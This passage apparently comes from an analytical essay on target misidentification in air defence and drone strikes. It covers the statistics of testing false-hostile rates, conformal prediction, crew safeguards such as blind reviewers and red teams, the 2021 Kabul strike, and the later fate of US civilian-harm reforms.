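A system's true error rate has to be well below the limit for it to pass reliably. At a true rate of 1 in 20,000, a system has only a 22% chance of classifying 30,000 tracks without an error. At 1 in 100,000, the chance is 74%.

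Even a false-alarm limit of 1 in 10,000 may not be strict enough. Over Iraq in 2003, there were about 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile. At that ratio, the system would produce four false alarms for every ten real missiles, so nearly three in ten of its "missile" labels would be wrong even if it caught every missile. A separate limit for each presumed identity would be even harder to prove, because testers would need 30,000 harmless aircraft labelled "suspect" and another 30,000 labelled "assumed friend".

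Putting an upper limit on operators' average bias takes far fewer tracks than showing that they almost never mistake an airliner for an attacker. Suppose their probability estimates for similar tracks vary with a standard deviation of 1 in log odds, and an air force wants to show that the excess shift between "suspect" and "assumed friend" is below 0.2, meaning that operators overstate the label's effect on the odds by less than about 22%. With about 310 independent answers under each label, an unbiased group of operators would have an 80% chance of passing.

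### Why replays are not independent

Testers can easily get 30,000 tracks by replaying 300 recorded flights 100 times each with small changes in speed or wind. If the software handles one version of a flight correctly, though, it will probably handle the other 99 correctly too. With *m* replays of each flight and a correlation of *r* between errors on the same flight, the test is worth roughly:

effective number of tracks = *n* ÷ [1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*]

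With 100 replays per flight and a correlation of 0.5, the 30,000 tracks provide about as much information as 600 independent ones, and the upper limit on the error rate is 0.5%. Testers cannot estimate the correlation from a test without errors, so the cautious choice is to count only the 300 flights, which gives an upper limit of 1%. If none of the 300 was a jet descending towards the battery with a dead transponder, no number of replays would have revealed the fault that killed the Tornado crew.

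Different flights can also share conditions. Suppose the false-hostile rate is 1 in 100,000 on days when IFF works and 1 in 100 on the 2% of days when it fails. The overall rate is then about 1 in 4,800, more than twice the limit. But if testers record all 30,000 tracks on one day, IFF will probably be working, and the system has a 73% chance of passing. Testers need many separate days, and should include some on which they deliberately break the IFF equipment.

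### A range of priors

Software can limit the effect of a wrong presumption by using a range of priors instead of one. It calculates the probability that an aircraft is hostile using the lowest and highest priors in the range, and withholds the label if the two results would lead to different labels. In the table, the software uses priors of 2% and 50% and labels an aircraft hostile if the calculated probability is above 50%.

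| Likelihood ratio of the evidence | With a 2% prior | With a 50% prior | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1% | 33% | Not hostile |
| 1.96 (no reply, IFF unreliable) | 4% | 66% | Withheld |
| 19.6 (no reply, IFF working well) | 29% | 95% | Withheld |
| 100 | 67% | 99% | Hostile |

To earn a "hostile" label, the evidence has to be strong enough to convince someone who began at the bottom of the range:

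likelihood ratio needed = threshold odds ÷ lowest prior odds

Here that is 1 ÷ 0.0204, or 49. The rule prevents a morning briefing by itself from making the software label a silent aircraft an enemy, but it works badly in a real raid. If half the aircraft are hostile and IFF works, a silent one is 95% likely to be an attacker, and the software would still withhold the label.

The software withholds the label less often if the range of priors is narrower. With priors of 1% to 5%, it does so only for likelihood ratios between 19 and 99. But a planner who is sure that no raid is coming may choose a range that leaves out the true probability. The method also assumes that the likelihood ratio is right. If IFF might be faulty, the software should use a range of likelihood ratios too.

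Withholding the label helps only if crews then treat the contact as unidentified. The crew of the Vincennes was under a standing order to assume that every unknown contact from Iran was an enemy, so software that withheld the label would have changed little.

In *Modeling Adversaries and Related Cognitive Biases*, a 2003 collection from the research organisation RAND, Kulick and Davis similarly recommend that analysts judging an enemy leader keep several models of that leader, so that they have to face their uncertainty. The collection describes a war game held in July 1990, weeks before Iraq invaded Kuwait. Officials spent two hours explaining that Saddam Hussein would never invade, then had to work through a scenario in which he might. One participant, a senior intelligence officer, was perhaps the first to conclude during the real crisis that an invasion was coming. This is the designers'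 own account of a success, and it doesn't show how often alternative models raise false alarms.

### Lists of possible identities

Conformal prediction is a method that gives a list of possible identities with a stated error rate. It works with any classifier that produces probabilities:

1. Collect *n* tracks of known identity that the classifier did not train on, called calibration tracks.
2. Score each track as 1 minus the probability that the classifier gave to its true identity, so that a high score means a bad miss.
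3. Choose an error rate α. Sort the scores from lowest to highest, and take the one at position (*n* + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up, as the cutoff.
4. For a new track, list every identity that would have a score at or below the cutoff.

With 999 calibration tracks and an error rate of 1%, the cutoff is the 990th lowest score. If that score is 0.93, the list includes every identity to which the classifier assigns a probability of at least 7%. An aircraft rated 80% hostile, 15% friendly and 5% civil gets the list "hostile or friendly", while one rated 97% hostile, 2% friendly and 1% civil gets "hostile" alone. A unit could require "hostile" to be the only entry before anyone treats the aircraft as an enemy.

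On average, the list leaves out the true identity at most 1% of the time. This holds even for a poor classifier, though its lists will be longer and less useful. The main assumption is that the new track is exchangeable with the calibration tracks, as if someone had shuffled them all together and drawn it at random.

An overall error rate of 1% allows ten errors among 1,000 aircraft, and if only 20 of those aircraft are hostile, the system could misclassify half of them. Engineers can avoid this by setting a separate cutoff for each identity, using only calibration tracks of that identity. A friendly aircraft can be listed as "hostile" alone only if "friendly" has been dropped from its list, so the cutoff for friendly aircraft directly limits their false-hostile rate. Civil aircraft need their own cutoff for the same reason.

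The guarantee covers all harmless aircraft, not just those labelled hostile. Suppose "hostile" is the only label given to 1% of the 980 harmless aircraft and to 18 of the 20 hostile ones. About 35% of the aircraft with only that label would then be harmless.

Conformal prediction also needs about as much data as an ordinary test. For an error rate of 1 in 10,000, engineers need at least 9,999 friendly calibration tracks, because with fewer the formula keeps "friendly" on every list. Even with 9,999, there is a 37% chance that the true rate is above 1 in 10,000, because the guarantee holds on average over the calibration sets engineers might have collected. To be 95% confident that the true rate is no higher than 1 in 10,000, they again need about 30,000 independent tracks.

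### When the battlefield changes

Separate cutoffs for each type of aircraft keep their guarantees when the mix of aircraft changes, but not when a type starts to look different to the sensors. Suppose the software drops "friendly" from the list for 0.1% of friends that answer IFF and 10% of friends that don't. If 5% of friends were silent in the calibration data, the error rate is 0.6%, below the guaranteed limit of 1%. If jamming then silences half of all friends, the error rate rises to 5%, and nothing on the display shows the change.

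Some versions of the method use feedback on their errors to adjust the cutoff. They would work poorly in air defence, because crews often never find out what an aircraft was.

Recent target-recognition experiments show how large such changes can be. Shaya's networks, trained on simple scenes, identified only 22.8% of the vehicles in cluttered ones. He didn't test conformal prediction, but its guarantee would not have applied in the cluttered scenes if the cutoff had been calibrated on the simple ones. Conformal prediction also can't list a type that the classifier wasn't trained to recognize. Gao and colleagues' drone-signal model can label a signal "unknown", but it still missed about 4% of the signals from unfamiliar types, which is 400 times the rate of 1 in 10,000. The comparison is loose, because mistaking one drone for another is not the same as calling a friend hostile, but these results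 fall far short of supporting a promise of that rate.

### Rules for the crew

Procedures can limit the bias even when nobody knows the right probabilities. Labels could expire, for example, so that "suspect" goes back to "unknown" after two minutes unless someone renews it with new evidence. On the Vincennes, the F-14 label came from a code that an operator saw at about 06:50, and the captain turned the firing key just after 06:54. An expiry rule would have forced a new check at about 06:52, when Aegis had still recorded only a code that airliners also use. But the track would have gone back to "unknown assumed enemy", so the standing order would also have had to change.

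Expiry also creates work. With 60 tracks and a two-minute limit, the crew would have to renew a label every two seconds, and would soon do it without checking the track. The rule makes more sense if it applies only to the few tracks that someone might fire on. The display should also keep the evidence behind an expired label, because a jet that gave a valid encrypted reply three minutes ago is still probably friendly.

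A unit could also require a second source before anyone labels a track hostile. This works only if the second source isn't prone to the same errors as the first. Two Patriot batteries agreed about the F/A-18 in 2003, so a rule that accepted any second report would have allowed the engagement. Requiring a different kind of sensor, or word from the people who controlled the returning jets, might have stopped it.

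Using the wrong check can be as dangerous as using none. In 1994, two American F-15s shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq and killed 26 people. In *Shoot, Don't Shoot*, a book for the Royal Australian Air Force on preventing catastrophic errors, Maclean (2017) argues that the pilots' decision to rely mainly on IFF Mode 1 was a key cause that the official investigations missed.

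An alarm for failed IFF would have helped Gettysburg's crew, who didn't know their system was faulty. The software could count how many aircraft already known to be friendly, such as jets the carrier has just launched, fail to answer. If 5% normally fail, the chance of four or more failures out of ten is about 1 in 1,000, so an alarm set at four would rarely go off by accident. If the true failure rate has risen to 50%, the alarm would sound 83% of the time. The software could then reduce the likelihood ratio of a missing reply from 19.6 to 1.96. But the alarm wouldn't detect a fault in a single aircraft, like the Tornado's.

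Finally, a reviewer who has not seen the presumed identity could judge the track from its altitude, speed and IFF replies. The reviewer should report how strongly the evidence supports each possible identity, not whether the aircraft is hostile, so that the crew can combine that judgement with its own prior without counting the prior twice. On the Vincennes, the reviewer would have seen a climbing aircraft with a code that airliners use. On the Gettysburg, the reviewer might well have agreed with the crew, because the friendly replies were missing from the display.

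Maclean proposes a related role, the "process guardian", which originated in incident management for the Australian dairy industry. His training programme teaches junior intelligence staff to recognise when a decision is going wrong and step in, partly because the lowest-ranking person in the room may know the most about a particular technology. But a process guardian who has heard the same briefing as the crew may share their expectation, so this role doesn't replace a blind reviewer.

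### What the safeguards cost

Each of these checks takes time that a crew may not have. A missile that flies at 300 metres a second and first appears on radar 30 kilometres away arrives in 100 seconds. Suppose it takes 40 seconds to fire an interceptor and see whether it hit, and each interceptor has a 70% chance of success. A crew that fires immediately has time for two attempts, and 9% of missiles get through. If the crew first spends 30 seconds checking a second source, it has time for only one attempt, and 30% get through.

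Whether the check is worthwhile depends partly on how many harmless aircraft there are for every missile. Suppose 1 in 10,000 harmless aircraft is labelled hostile, the crew fires at everything labelled hostile, and the check catches nine in ten of these false labels. With 4,000 harmless aircraft for every missile, the check prevents 36 mistaken engagements per 100 missiles but lets 21 more missiles through. The check is worthwhile if the two errors are equally bad, but not if a missile strike is twice as bad as a mistaken shootdown. With 40 harmless aircraft for every missile, as in a heavy raid, the check prevents fewer than one mistaken engagement per 100 missiles and still lets 21 more missiles through.

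The right amount of checking depends on how common attackers are, so a crew with the wrong presumption will also choose the wrong amount. A rule based on the time left would be more robust. The crew would make all the checks while the object is far away, then drop them in a fixed order as the last chance to fire approaches. Commanders should settle that order in advance.

Holding fire can also be dangerous. The crew of the Stark failed to identify a real threat in 1987, and Maclean warns that in operations, not deciding can carry an even greater risk. The American counter-drone memorandum of September 2026 reflects a similar concern. According to ExecutiveGov, it tells commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the systems, but this applies to approving equipment and does not change the rules for using it.

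### The Kabul drone strike

Lack of time explains much less about the American drone strike on a car in Kabul on 29 August 2021, because the team watched the car for eight hours before destroying it. An official review named confirmation bias as a cause. Three days earlier, a suicide bomber at the airport had killed 13 American service members and an estimated 170 Afghans (Stars and Stripes, 2022). The Americans then received intelligence that someone in a Toyota Corolla was planning another attack, and they followed and destroyed a white Corolla. According to JURIST's *Military investigation finds US Kabul drone strike caused by errors* (2021), the strike killed three men and seven children. One of the men, Zemerai Ahmadi, worked for an American humanitarian organisation.

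Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, reviewed the strike and found no violation of law. He blamed "execution errors combined with confirmation bias and communication breakdowns", according to Axios' *Pentagon review finds no violation of law in drone strike* (2021). In CBS News' summary of his account, the team's expectation led them to see the driver's activity over those eight hours as sinister. The team also failed to notice a child just before the strike.

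Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* lists some of what the team saw: a very common model of car, a man handing over a bag, and people filling water containers in a city with water shortages. Each of these is about as likely from an aid worker as from a bomber, so the likelihood ratios should be close to 1. Slightly overstating each ratio adds up over eight hours. If a team starts out 20% sure that it is watching a bomber and gives each of six such acts a likelihood ratio of 1.5, it ends up 74% sure, even though the acts are almost no evidence either way.

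The case for confirmation bias is stronger here than in most of the air defence accidents, because the team had time to collect evidence and apparently misread a lot of it, but it isn't conclusive. After the airport bombing, the team had good reason to start out thinking an attack was likely. The report on the strike is also classified, so outsiders can't check how the team weighed each observation. Just Security's *The Missing Kabul Drone Strike Report* notes that the Pentagon released only a one-page fact sheet.

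According to Army Times' *Watchdog finds no misconduct in mistaken Afghan airstrike* (2021), Said recommended a red team, a group assigned to question the strike team's conclusions, for self-defence strikes like the one in Kabul, which commanders carry out quickly. In Kabul, a red team would have had eight hours to ask how often ordinary drivers do what the watched driver did. But people who have read the same warning and watched the same video as the strike team may make the same mistake, so at least one member should see the video without the warning. An air defence crew with two minutes to decide could use a single blind reviewer, but would hardly have time for a debate.

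### What became of the reforms

In January 2022, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin ordered a plan to reduce civilian harm, and the Department of Defense released the *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan* that August. The plan has 11 objectives and 133 actions. Objective 5 is to reduce the misidentification of targets, and it specifically mentions confirmation bias. It directs combatant commands to set up red teams, train people about cognitive bias before they deploy, and publish a policy on how certain an identification must be. It also requires standard terms for levels of certainty and a school for red teams. None of the actions under this objective sets a maximum error rate or mentions air defence.

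The DoD Inspector General (2026) found that the Army had reopened its red team school, which held its first course in August 2023, and that the Joint Special Operations Command had added bias training to its mission rehearsals. But the department did not fully complete any of the 11 objectives by the planned date of September 2025. Objective 5 went from "partially complete" to "at risk", and Army officials said they had stopped paying for red team instructors.

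The Inspector General recommended that the Joint Staff give commands sample policies on identification and sample training on bias. The Joint Staff replied that it already shared such material, and the recommendation remains unresolved. The law still requires a civilian casualty policy and a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, but the Pentagon's policy chief rejected a call for a plan to comply with it.

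Under Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, the Pentagon's civilian protection programme shrank from a little under 200 people to about two dozen, according to ProPublica's *Top Commanders Told Hegseth Not to Cut Civilian Protection Program*. Some had acted as a red team and challenged proposed strikes. Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, had warned that cuts would increase the risk of misidentifying targets. Its civilian protection staff fell from 16 to one. *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (Turse, 2026) reports that the Pentagon also scrapped a records database and developed an AI assistant to speed up the remaining work. Faster assessments do not replace staff who challenge proposed strikes.

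Critics have linked the cuts to the American strike on a school in Minab, Iran, in February 2026, which killed more than 100 children. ProPublica reports that early accounts of the unpublished investigation attribute the strike to outdated intelligence. If those accounts are right, the error did not begin with confirmation bias. A red team could still have caught it by asking how old the information was, but the public record doesn't show whether one would have.

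In April 2026, the Pentagon's policy chief proposed restoring the civilian protection programme with 70 full-time staff. Hegseth had not approved the proposal by the end of August, according to *Pentagon explores partially restoring civilian protection program* (Fadel and Bowman, 2026), and no decision appears to be public. The Pentagon says it "remains committed" to its responsibilities, according to ProPublica's *Empty Seat*, which covers the United States' absence from an international group on civilian harm that it co-founded.

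### What states have agreed to

International commitments have concentrated on automation bias. The training clause of the Political Declaration on military AI, quoted in Kahn and colleagues' 2026 paper on West Point cadets, uses the words "should ensure". The declaration is not legally binding, so a state that endorses it makes a political promise to train people but does not have to test them or keep errors below a set rate.

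Government experts have been discussing autonomous weapons at the United Nations under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Their provisional text of May 2025 calls for measures to "detect, correct or mitigate, as much as possible, automation bias". This wording is broader because it covers detecting the bias as well as training against it, but the provisional text is not binding. Neither clause mentions confirmation bias, so a state could follow both and still let a "suspect" label distort how its crews read the evidence.

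The law of war requires forces to distinguish civilians from combatants and to take precautions to protect civilians. It doesn't specify how many mistakes are too many, so each state has to set its own limit and decide how much testing is enough to prove that a system stays within it.
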